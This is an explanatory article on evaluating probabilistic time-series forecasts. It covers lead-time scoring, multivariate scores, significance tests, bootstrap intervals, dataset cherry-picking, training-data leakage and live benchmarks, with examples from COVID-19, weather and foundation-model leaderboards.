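Decision weights are compatible with proper scoring because a sum of strictly proper scores with positive weights still identifies the true distribution at each step, as Ziel and Berk (2019) note in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*. They consider equal weights, a common default, usually plausible because all the steps are on the same scale. The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the results, since any of the three models in this example could win under a suitable choice of weights.

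### When the curves cross

Curves often cross because the information that helps with the next step is different from the information that helps much later. Take a series that fluctuates around a fixed mean, where each value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. One forecaster repeats the last value and another always predicts the mean. With normal values, the ratio of the first forecaster's average error to the second's at lead time $h$ is

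$$\sqrt{2\,(1-0.9^h)}.$$

The ratio of the last-value forecaster's error to the other's is 0.45 at the first step and passes 1 between steps 6 and 7. Over a 12-step horizon, the last-value forecaster's average error is 7% lower, although its error is higher on half of the steps. Over 24 steps, its average error is 12% higher. Two benchmarks that use the same series with these two horizons would therefore rank the forecasters differently, and neither average would show that the ranking changes after step 6.

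A user who sees the curves can beat either forecaster by using the last value for six steps and the mean after that. A blend that shifts gradually from the last value to the mean is better still at every step. The evaluator should choose the switching point on earlier data, because the place where the curves cross in a small test set may be noise.

Real comparisons show the same pattern. *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2024) used symmetric MAPE to compare a neural network, NHITS, with six classical methods on 99,140 monthly, quarterly and yearly series. NHITS had the lowest error overall and at the last step, but at the first step it was about level with exponential smoothing (ETS) and the Theta method.

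The follow-up, *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025), covers 24 methods and 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. NHITS again came first overall and at the last step, but two classical methods, ETS and Theta, beat all the others one step ahead. A company that makes a new forecast every month and acts only on the next month's value would do better with either of these than with NHITS.

Both studies compare only the first and last steps, so they don't show where the curves cross. In each study, about 95% of the series come from the M4 competition and every series has a single forecast origin, so the crossing still needs testing on other kinds of data.

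Cerqueira and colleagues also found that ETS ranked second on average but did poorly on the tenth of the series where its own errors were largest. NHITS was best on normal observations, while ETS, Theta and another neural network did better on anomalous ones, meaning values outside the seasonal naive's 99% interval.

Splitting scores by anomaly needs more caution than splitting them by lead time. A user knows the lead time when the forecast arrives, but learns only afterwards whether the value was anomalous. Scoring only the anomalies is also improper, for the same reason that scoring only extreme days is.

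### One to four weeks ahead in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemic forecasters commonly report scores by lead time, because health agencies use next week's forecast differently from next month's. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 28 models that predicted weekly deaths in the United States over 79 weeks. They used the weighted interval score described by Bracher and colleagues, which approximates CRPS from a list of quantiles. The baseline's median forecast was the number of deaths in the most recent week. Averaged over the 50 states, the scores were:

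| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's score | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |
| Scores of those models | 24.9 to 34.3 | 39.9 to 65.2 |
| Best score divided by the baseline's | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The baseline's score almost doubles between one and four weeks, close to what the square-root rule predicts. The best score rises by only 60%, so it gets worse with lead time but improves relative to the baseline. A reader needs both the raw scores and the ratios to see this. One plausible reason the ratio improves is that repeating last week's number produces larger errors the longer a wave has been rising or falling.

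The paper's main results table combines all four weeks. In it, 18 models beat the baseline, but at least seven of them did not beat it on the average one-week score. The comparison is slightly rough, because the table adjusts for teams forecasting different weeks and places, while the averages by lead time apparently don't. Still, someone planning next week's hospital staffing should check a model's one-week score before choosing it from the combined table.

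The Hub's ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, was the best model in the combined table. The baseline beat its one-week-ahead forecasts in three weeks but never beat its four-week-ahead forecasts. The ensemble's worst week for one-week forecasts was in January 2021, when 9 of 26 other models beat it. Its worst week for four-week forecasts was in December 2020, when 15 of 26 did.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, a later evaluation of the Hub's case forecasts, reports scores and interval coverage separately for one and four weeks ahead. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* puts its three- and four-week results in a supplement because its authors consider those forecasts of limited use. This effectively gives those lead times zero weight in the main comparison.

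The curves can also cross more than once. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters for forecasting COVID-19 cases* reports that its model did best relative to the reference models at one and four weeks ahead for cases, and at three and four weeks ahead for deaths. Comparing only the first and last steps would miss the model's weaker relative performance on cases at two and three weeks ahead.

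### Weather models by lead time

Weather forecasters have long drawn such curves, and developers of AI models do the same. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's newest global weather model with its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, by CRPS for each variable and lead time up to 15 days. The new model has a lower CRPS for most combinations of variable and lead time. The main exceptions are some variables at 6 hours and occasionally at 12.

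Rasp and colleagues argue that the 6-hour losses hardly matter, because global forecasts take about seven hours to produce, so a 6-hour forecast is out of date before anyone can use it. This is a good reason to give that lead time no weight, but it doesn't apply to the losses at 12 hours.

The delay also means that a user's lead time is shorter than the model's. Suppose someone at 4 p.m. wants to know about rain at 6 p.m., two hours away. The latest available WeatherNext 3 forecast starts from 9 a.m., so the model has to predict nine hours ahead. A version that started only every six hours would have to predict 12 hours ahead, from 6 a.m. In tests on rainfall, hourly starts gained two to three hours of lead time. So if two models have identical curves, the one that is updated more often can be more useful.

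Error curves can also show how much further ahead one model can forecast than another with the same error. Rasp and colleagues translate an improvement of roughly 5% in upper-air forecasts into about six extra hours. In the electricity example, a model with an error 5% below A's at a lead time of 24 hours would match A's error at 21.7 hours, a gain of 2.3 hours. Many users will find a gain in hours easier to interpret than a percentage.

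AI models' advantage can shrink with lead time. *Beyond the record (2026)* tests four AI systems on record-breaking weather against the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, using a threshold-weighted CRPS:

| Type of record | Improvement at 2 days | Improvement at 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18.0% to 34.4% | 1.9% to 10.1% |
| Cold | 33.7% to 40.6% | 8.9% to 16.8% |

For heat records, the AI systems' large advantage at two days ahead has mostly disappeared by ten. In the COVID-19 forecasts, by contrast, the best ratio to the baseline improved with lead time. The comparisons differ, though, because the weather models are measured against a strong competing system, while the COVID-19 baseline is last week's number. A single average for heat records would hide the shrinking advantage, which is the most useful finding.

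Developers also weight lead times when they choose which version of a model to release. For its probabilistic models, *Otter Weather (2026)* selects versions by their average CRPS from one to three days ahead, but reports results from one to ten days. A version that was slightly worse at two days and much better at eight would be rejected. This rule is reasonable if users care most about the next three days, but it makes the published scores at longer lead times a poor guide to what the method could achieve.

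### Totals depend on how the steps move together

Even a complete set of scores by lead time leaves something out. Suppose a shop's daily sales forecast for the coming week is normal with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10 for each day. The forecast for the weekly total depends on whether a good Monday makes a good Tuesday more likely:

| Correlation between any two days | Standard deviation of the total | 90% interval for the total |
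|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 656 to 744 |
| 0.5 | 52.9 | 613 to 787 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 585 to 815 |

The daily forecasts are the same in all three rows, so all three get the same CRPS on each day, whatever the sales turn out to be. CRPS for Tuesday uses only Tuesday's distribution and Tuesday's sales. Averaging the seven daily scores, with any weights, adds no information about how sales on different days are related.

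The difference matters to a shop that orders stock once a week. A manager who assumes that the days are independent and accepts a 5% risk of running out will order 744 units. If the correlation between days is actually 0.5, that order has a 21% risk of running out.

The most direct solution is to score the total itself. With a true correlation of 0.5, the independent forecast has half the correct standard deviation for the total, and its expected CRPS is 32.3, 8% worse than the correct forecast's 29.9. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation (2024)* generalizes this idea by applying simpler scores to totals and other quantities computed from the forecast.

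An evaluator can only do this if the model forecasts the total directly or supplies whole sample paths, each a possible course of the week. The separate quantiles for each step that GIFT-Eval and fev-bench score are not enough. Similarly, a planner can't work out an interval for the four-week total from the Hub's quantiles of weekly deaths.

Training by CRPS at each step also fails to measure how values vary together. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained a weather model only on CRPS at each place and time, so the training score did not directly reward realistic patterns across the map. They fed the same 32 random numbers into all parts of the network for each simulated step, which encourages variations that fit together across the globe. They had to test the joint behaviour separately, and it was better than that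 of the previous leading model in most of the cases they examined.

### The energy score and the variogram score

The energy score extends CRPS to whole paths. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the actual path and $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{X}'$ are two independent paths drawn from the forecast, it is

$$\text{ES} = E\,\lVert\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{y}\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,\lVert\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With one step, this is the second form of CRPS. The score is strictly proper for the joint distribution of all the steps.

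The energy score reacts weakly to errors in dependence. Suppose two steps always move together and each is standard normal. The true forecast has an expected energy score of 0.798, while one that treats the steps as independent scores 0.857, only 7% worse. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) cites the same 7% as the worst case considered in an earlier study by Pinson and Tastu.

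Ziel and Berk dispute the conclusion that the energy score can't detect such errors. A small difference in score can still be reliable if it varies little from one forecast to the next, so they test whether the difference is statistically significant instead of judging its size. They find that the energy score does comparably well by that standard. But their version of the two-step experiment used 512 forecasts with 16,384 sample paths each, far more than most benchmarks have.

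The variogram score looks at the differences between steps:

$$\text{VS}_p = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\bigl(|y_i-y_j|^p - E\,|X_i-X_j|^p\bigr)^2.$$

The evaluator chooses the power $p$ and the weights $w_{ij}$, and can give neighbouring days more weight. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts (2015)* applies both scores with lead times as the components. In the shop example with $p = 1$, two days differ by 11.3 units on average under the independent forecast but by 8.0 under the true correlation of 0.5, and the score penalises this gap.

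The variogram score's main weakness is that it misses errors shared by every day. Adding 20 units to each day's forecast leaves the differences between days unchanged, and therefore the score too, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Alexander and colleagues simulated data from models fitted to commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, and found that the variogram score with $p = 0.5$ did better than the energy score and than the variogram score with other powers.

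Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often each score detects a known error. In one experiment they treated a model fitted to solar power data as the truth, then damaged its forecasts in three ways and compared them over 30 test windows. They also estimated how much profit each kind of damage would cost a company that sells the power a day ahead. The last three columns give the probability of detecting the error, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

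| Damage to the forecast | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

CRPS detects the missing correlations no more often than chance would, and the variogram score is equally bad at detecting the added constant, the most damaging of the three errors. Using both scores would detect all three errors.

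This was an easy test. In simulations with subtler errors, which the log score would detect 80% of the time, the energy and variogram scores detected missing positive correlations only about a quarter of the time, even with the most favourable number of sample paths. Marcotte and colleagues recommend increasing both the number of paths and the number of test windows. Adding paths is feasible but helps only up to a point. Adding windows always helps but isn't always practical, although the data sometimes exist already. For example, a widely used electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but papers typically evaluate models on only seven windows of it.

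## Testing whether a lead is larger than the noise

In September 2026, The Forecasting Company compared zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval and placed its own t0-beta third, with a relative CRPS of 0.4738, and Datadog's Toto-2.0-2.5B fourth, with 0.4759. Running both models again on the same data would give nearly the same numbers, so the important question is whether t0-beta would still lead on other data, such as a later test period for the same series or a different set of datasets.

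t0-beta leads by 0.44%. Both scores are geometric means over 97 tasks, so the gap is the average of 97 log ratios of the two models' errors. If the tasks are independent and the log ratios have a standard deviation of $s$, the average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{97}$. A 95% interval would exclude a tie only if $s$ were below about 2.2%, which means the ratio of the models' errors would have to be nearly the same on every task. If $s$ were 10%, the interval would run from 2.4% better to 1.6% worse, and it would take about 2,000 independent tasks to exclude a tie.

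### One dataset: the Diebold-Mariano test

Economists usually compare two forecasters on a single series with a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Let $d_t$ be model A's loss on forecast $t$ minus model B's, where the loss can be absolute error, squared error or CRPS. With $T$ forecasts and an average difference of $\bar{d}$, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{V/T}}, \qquad V = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k,$$

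where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart, and $h$ is the lead time. If the models are equally accurate on average, $DM$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

$V$ includes covariances because forecast windows overlap. Suppose two models forecast a city's electricity demand 24 hours ahead and issue a new forecast every hour. The forecasts from noon and 1 p.m. share 23 hours, so a power cut at 3 p.m. spoils both. If the correlation between differences falls linearly from 1 at lag 0 to zero at lag 24, $V$ is 24 times $\gamma_0$. A test period of 876 hours then contains about as much information as 36 independent forecasts.

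Suppose model A's error is 1 MW lower on average and the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 4 MW. Ignoring the overlap gives a test statistic of 7.4 in absolute value, which looks highly significant. The correct value is 1.5, which isn't significant.

The evaluator has to estimate $V$ from the data, and the usual estimator can be too low. The statistics software company Aptech documents the common choice, a Newey-West estimate with $h-1$ lags, which gives less weight to longer lags. In this example it would come out near 16 times $\gamma_0$ instead of 24, for a statistic of about 1.85. A further correction, from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies the statistic by

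$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}.$$

This barely matters with 876 forecasts, but with 100 forecasts at a lead time of 24 it shrinks the statistic by almost a quarter.

Dependence can also arise without overlap, for example in comparisons with a naive benchmark, as Coroneo and Iacone (2021) mention in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*. They show that the test gets worse at detecting real differences as the dependence grows. An insignificant result on such data is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. The test also compares only averages over the whole period. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) points out that this can miss episodes in which one method was clearly better, such as an inflation surge between two calm years.

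### Several lead times at once

An operator who runs the test separately at 24 lead times should expect some false alarms. If the 24 results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71%. Correlation between the lead times lowers this chance but doesn't eliminate it.

Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, proposes two joint tests. The first tests whether a model has the lower average loss over all lead times, with weights that the evaluator chooses. It is close to an ordinary Diebold-Mariano test on averaged loss differences, which *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) uses to compare forecasts of GDP and inflation over eight lead times. The second tests for "uniform" superiority, meaning a lower expected loss at every lead time. Its statistic is the smallest of the separate Diebold-Mariano statistics, so a model can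 fail the test because of a single bad lead time.

The published critical values for the uniform test are too low. Quaedvlieg derived them by assuming that the models are equally good at every lead time. The smallest of the many statistics is then usually well below zero, so even a modest value appears significant. But a model also fails to be uniformly superior if it is much better at nine lead times and only equal at the tenth. In that case the smallest statistic is almost always the one from the tenth, which has a standard normal distribution. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023) prove in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* that the correct 5% critical value is the one-sided normal value, 1.645.

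With ten independent lead times, Quaedvlieg's method would give a critical value of −0.65 and a false-alarm rate of 74% in the case just described. Real lead times are correlated, which reduces the distortion, but it was still mostly severe in the simulations by Monschang and colleagues.

Monschang and colleagues also rechecked four of the economic series that Quaedvlieg had used to compare iterated forecasts, which feed a model's own predictions back in, with direct forecasts, which come from a model fitted separately for each lead time. On two of the series, he had found the iterated forecasts significantly better for every maximum lead time he tested, from 2 to 24 months. With the correct critical value, they were significantly better only when the maximum was 2 months. Monschang and colleagues published the correction in 2026 in the same journal as the original.

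### Many datasets: tests based on ranks

A benchmark needs a verdict across datasets, and machine-learning papers often follow a procedure that Janez Demšar recommended in 2006. The evaluator ranks $m$ models on each of $n$ datasets and adds up the ranks. The Friedman test then checks whether the rank sums $R_j$ differ by more than chance:

$$S = \frac{12}{n\,m(m+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(R_j - \frac{n(m+1)}{2}\right)^2.$$

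If all the models are equally good, $S$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. A large value says only that some models differ. To find out which, the evaluator applies the Nemenyi test, which declares two models different if their average ranks are further apart than a critical distance,

$$z^*\sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6n}},$$

where $z^*$ grows with the number of pairs compared.

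The 2024 GIFT-Eval results cover 21 entries and 97 tasks. With a Bonferroni correction that divides the 5% error rate among all 210 pairs, the critical distance is about 3.3 ranks. PatchTST led Moirai-Large by 0.27 ranks, so the test can't separate them. It also can't separate PatchTST from Chronos-Base, which was eighth and 2.6 ranks behind.

The result of this test depends on which other models are in the table, because average ranks do. In the first example from Benavoli and colleagues, algorithms A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any direct comparison is a tie. They then add three algorithms, which all finish between B and A on the datasets where B wins, but never between them on the others. The average ranks of A and B are now 1.5 apart, which exceeds the critical distance of 1.4, so the difference between the tied algorithms counts as significant.

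Extra models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation where B was clearly better than A, a direct sign test on 20 datasets detected the difference 94% of the time. After three much stronger models were added to the comparison, the rank test detected it less than 5% of the time, because the critical distance had grown but the gap between A and B had not.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two models with a test that uses only those two models' results. The sign test counts how often each model wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the differences by size, which usually makes it more sensitive, but it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed. Both tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons when many pairs of models are compared.

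A sign test says something useful about t0-beta and Toto-2.0-2.5B. These are their head-to-head results on fev-bench, as The Forecasting Company reports them:

| Tasks | Won by t0-beta | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| With covariates | 29 of 42 | 2% |
| Without covariates | 17 of 58 | 0.2% |
| All | 46 of 100 | 48% |

The total is nearly tied because two differences in opposite directions offset each other. Users have reason to prefer t0-beta if they have covariates and Toto if they don't. t0-beta has the higher overall skill score, 46.7% to 44.4%, which means about 4% less error than Toto. The percentages in the last column are calculated as if the tasks were independent, so they somewhat overstate the evidence.

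### Resampling the tasks

A significance test gives a yes or no, while an interval also shows how large the difference might be. Shchur and colleagues prefer intervals for this reason, and compute them for fev-bench with a paired bootstrap. They draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. For each drawn task they use both models' errors, which makes the bootstrap paired. They then recompute the win rate and skill score, repeat the draw and calculation 1,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the results for each measure as its interval.

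Here is a small invented case with three datasets at two horizons each:

| Task | A's error ÷ B's error |
|---|---|
| 1. Electricity, short | 0.85 |
| 2. Electricity, long | 0.86 |
| 3. Road traffic, short | 0.94 |
| 4. Road traffic, long | 0.92 |
| 5. Server load, short | 1.02 |
| 6. Server load, long | 1.01 |

The geometric mean is 0.931, so A has about 7% less error. Three possible resamples give:

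| Tasks drawn | Geometric mean | Won by A |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.929 | 4 of 6 |
| 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0.975 | 2 of 6 |
| 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 | 0.902 | 5 of 6 |

The middle 95% of the geometric means over all possible resamples runs from about 0.88 to 0.98. This range excludes 1, so A appears to be better.

Pairing matters because some tasks are hard for every model. If the evaluator resampled each model's score separately, both intervals would be wide and probably overlap, even if A beat B slightly on every task. Shchur and colleagues therefore publish intervals only for pairs of models.

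On fev-bench, the intervals for scaled quantile loss separate Chronos-2 from each of the other 20 models tested. Its error is about 8% below that of the second-place model, TiRex, a foundation model from NX-AI. The intervals do not separate TiRex from TimesFM-2.5. Their skill scores are 42.6% and 42.2%, and TimesFM-2.5 leads on MASE, 30.2% to 30.0%. Shchur and colleagues conclude that either could come second with a different selection or weighting of tasks. Newer models have since scored higher than all three.

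### Tasks that share a dataset

Resampling the tasks one by one is a mistake in the small example. Each dataset gives almost the same result at both horizons, so the six ratios are really three pairs. Resampling them separately treats the second electricity result as new evidence, when it mostly repeats the first.

Resampling whole datasets fixes this. With three datasets there are only 27 equally likely draws. One draw is electricity three times, with a geometric mean of 0.855, and another is server load three times, with 1.015. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from 0.855 to 1.015. It now includes 1 and no longer supports the claim that A is better. Three datasets are too few for a trustworthy bootstrap in any case, and reporting six would hide that.

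On GIFT-Eval, 21 datasets appear at three horizons and 34 at one. If the log ratios of tasks from the same dataset have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{s^2}{97}\left(1 + \frac{126}{97}\,\rho\right),$$

since each of the 21 datasets contributes six ordered pairs of tasks. A correlation of 0.5 makes the correct interval 28% wider than the naive one, and a correlation of 0.8 makes it 43% wider. With a standard deviation of 10%, the margin of error for t0-beta and Toto would grow from 2.0% to 2.8%.

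fev-bench has the same problem in a different form. It avoids repeating horizons, but it often uses the same data at several frequencies. For example, it includes electricity data from the Texas grid operator ERCOT by the hour, day, week and month. Grouping the 100 tasks by dataset name leaves about 60 groups. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.5 within groups would widen the intervals by about 24%, and 0.8 would widen them by 37%.

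Shchur and colleagues draw individual tasks in their bootstrap, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Chronos-2's lead over TiRex is likely large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, which would make the models tied for second place even harder to separate. Because fev-bench publishes its scores for every task, anyone can rerun the bootstrap by drawing whole groups of tasks instead.

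### Choosing the datasets afterwards

A bootstrap interval describes only the tasks that the evaluator chose to report. Suppose two models are equally good and each wins on 7 of 14 datasets. If one model's developer reports only four of its wins, the model's win rate is 100% in the reported results and in every resample of them, so the interval has zero width.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much room such choices leave. They ran 13 forecasting methods on a collection of common benchmark datasets, ranked them by symmetric MAPE, and searched for the subset that made each method look best:

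| Datasets reported | Methods that can come first | Methods that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not given in the text | 77% |

Papers in the field typically use three to six datasets. Either Informer or TCN, two neural networks whose ranks ranged from 1 to 13, could come first on a selected set of five datasets, and TCN could also do so on a set of six. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

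These figures show what a determined developer could do, but they don't measure how often it happens. Choosing favorable datasets can also mislead outside forecasting. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately useless classification method that discards the first quarter of each series. The method appears to be a clear improvement when tested on 20 datasets chosen to favor it, but not when tested on the full archive.

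A fixed benchmark like GIFT-Eval prevents developers from choosing the datasets, but they still choose what to submit. If someone tries ten equally good versions of a model on the test tasks and keeps the best, its score will be about 1.5 standard errors too good on average, assuming the noise in the versions' scores is independent. With a standard error of 0.5%, this bias is about 0.75%, which is more than the gap between third and fourth place. Developers can also choose which measure to emphasise. Meyer and colleagues guard against this by checking that the rank of t0-alpha, their smaller model, is stable across the leaderboard's 11 measures.

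### Training on the test data

Foundation models and benchmarks both draw on public series. If a model has trained on the values it later has to predict, its score will be better than it should be, and a bootstrap interval won't correct that bias. Even a small leak can change the order of the top models. Cutting the error by 20% on 2 of 97 tasks lowers the geometric mean by 0.46%, slightly more than t0-beta's lead over Toto.

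Both large benchmarks depend on developers to report what they trained their models on. If a model was trained on a task's data, GIFT-Eval only flags the result, while fev-bench replaces it with Chronos-Bolt's. Shchur and colleagues considered dropping such tasks, but dropping them for one model would mean testing it on different tasks from the others, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

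Because 28 of Moirai-2.0's scores were replaced with those of Chronos-Bolt, the two models automatically tie on those 28 tasks, which moves their pairwise result toward a draw.

fev-bench's rule also has a gap. It counts training on the model's test series as overlap only if the frequency is the same. A model that trained on hourly ERCOT data can therefore enter the daily ERCOT task as if the data were new, although daily values are just summaries of hourly ones. Outsiders can't easily check the reports either. Shchur and colleagues note that detecting from a model's behaviour whether it saw a dataset is still an unsolved research problem.

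### Scoring only the future

A live benchmark avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before the true values exist. In LiveHouse-TS, Wen and colleagues score each model only on values published after the model joined. Their first results appear to cast doubt on the rankings from established benchmarks. GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME all rank Chronos-2 first among the models they share, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. On LiveHouse-TS, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 have the best average ranks by CRPS, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 come last among the eight foundation models.

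Wen and colleagues attribute most of this to how well the models handle changing data. The evidence is thin, because the ranking covers about a month and only 10 of the 17 datasets. With 10 datasets, a model has to win at least nine for its lead to be significant under a sign test. The results also conflict. In four weekly CRPS rankings from the same benchmark, first place alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. Two of these models are at the bottom of the monthly table.

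TimesFM-2.5 has the best average rank of all 12 methods on squared error but falls behind a classical ARIMA model on CRPS. The scoring may be part of the explanation. LiveHouse-TS scores a model without quantiles as if its point forecast had no uncertainty, which would produce this result if the evaluation used only TimesFM-2.5's point forecasts. Wen and colleagues instead attribute the result to poor calibration. Checking how often the outcomes fell inside each model's intervals would show which explanation is right.

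FUTURE-TS, another live-style benchmark, gives a different order. It ranks models only on values that weren't available when their developers froze them, and it rejects submissions that don't declare their training data. In its preview results for 47 models, Chronos-2 is 5th, TimesFM-2.5 is 7th and Toto-1.0 is 21st. If leaked data were the main reason Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 rank high elsewhere, both should have dropped here as well.

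FUTURE-TS also groups models into tiers when their rank intervals overlap. Places 4 to 10 form a single tier, so Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 count as tied. Tiers are a better way to present a leaderboard than a list of places separated by differences in the third decimal, but they can't catch every problem. IBM's PatchTST-FM-r1 is 45th of 47 with a score of −1.69, while the top ten models all score above 0.15. It led GIFT-Eval's probabilistic ranking under one filter in April 2026, so a faulty run seems a likelier explanation than poor forecasting.

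Live benchmarks are also slow. A monthly series produces only 12 new values a year, and Shchur and colleagues point out that developers can't wait months to learn whether a change helped. A developer can use a fixed benchmark for daily work, then freeze the finished model for a live test. A buyer can get results sooner by testing models on private data, such as last month's sales from its own shops, because no public model has trained on it.
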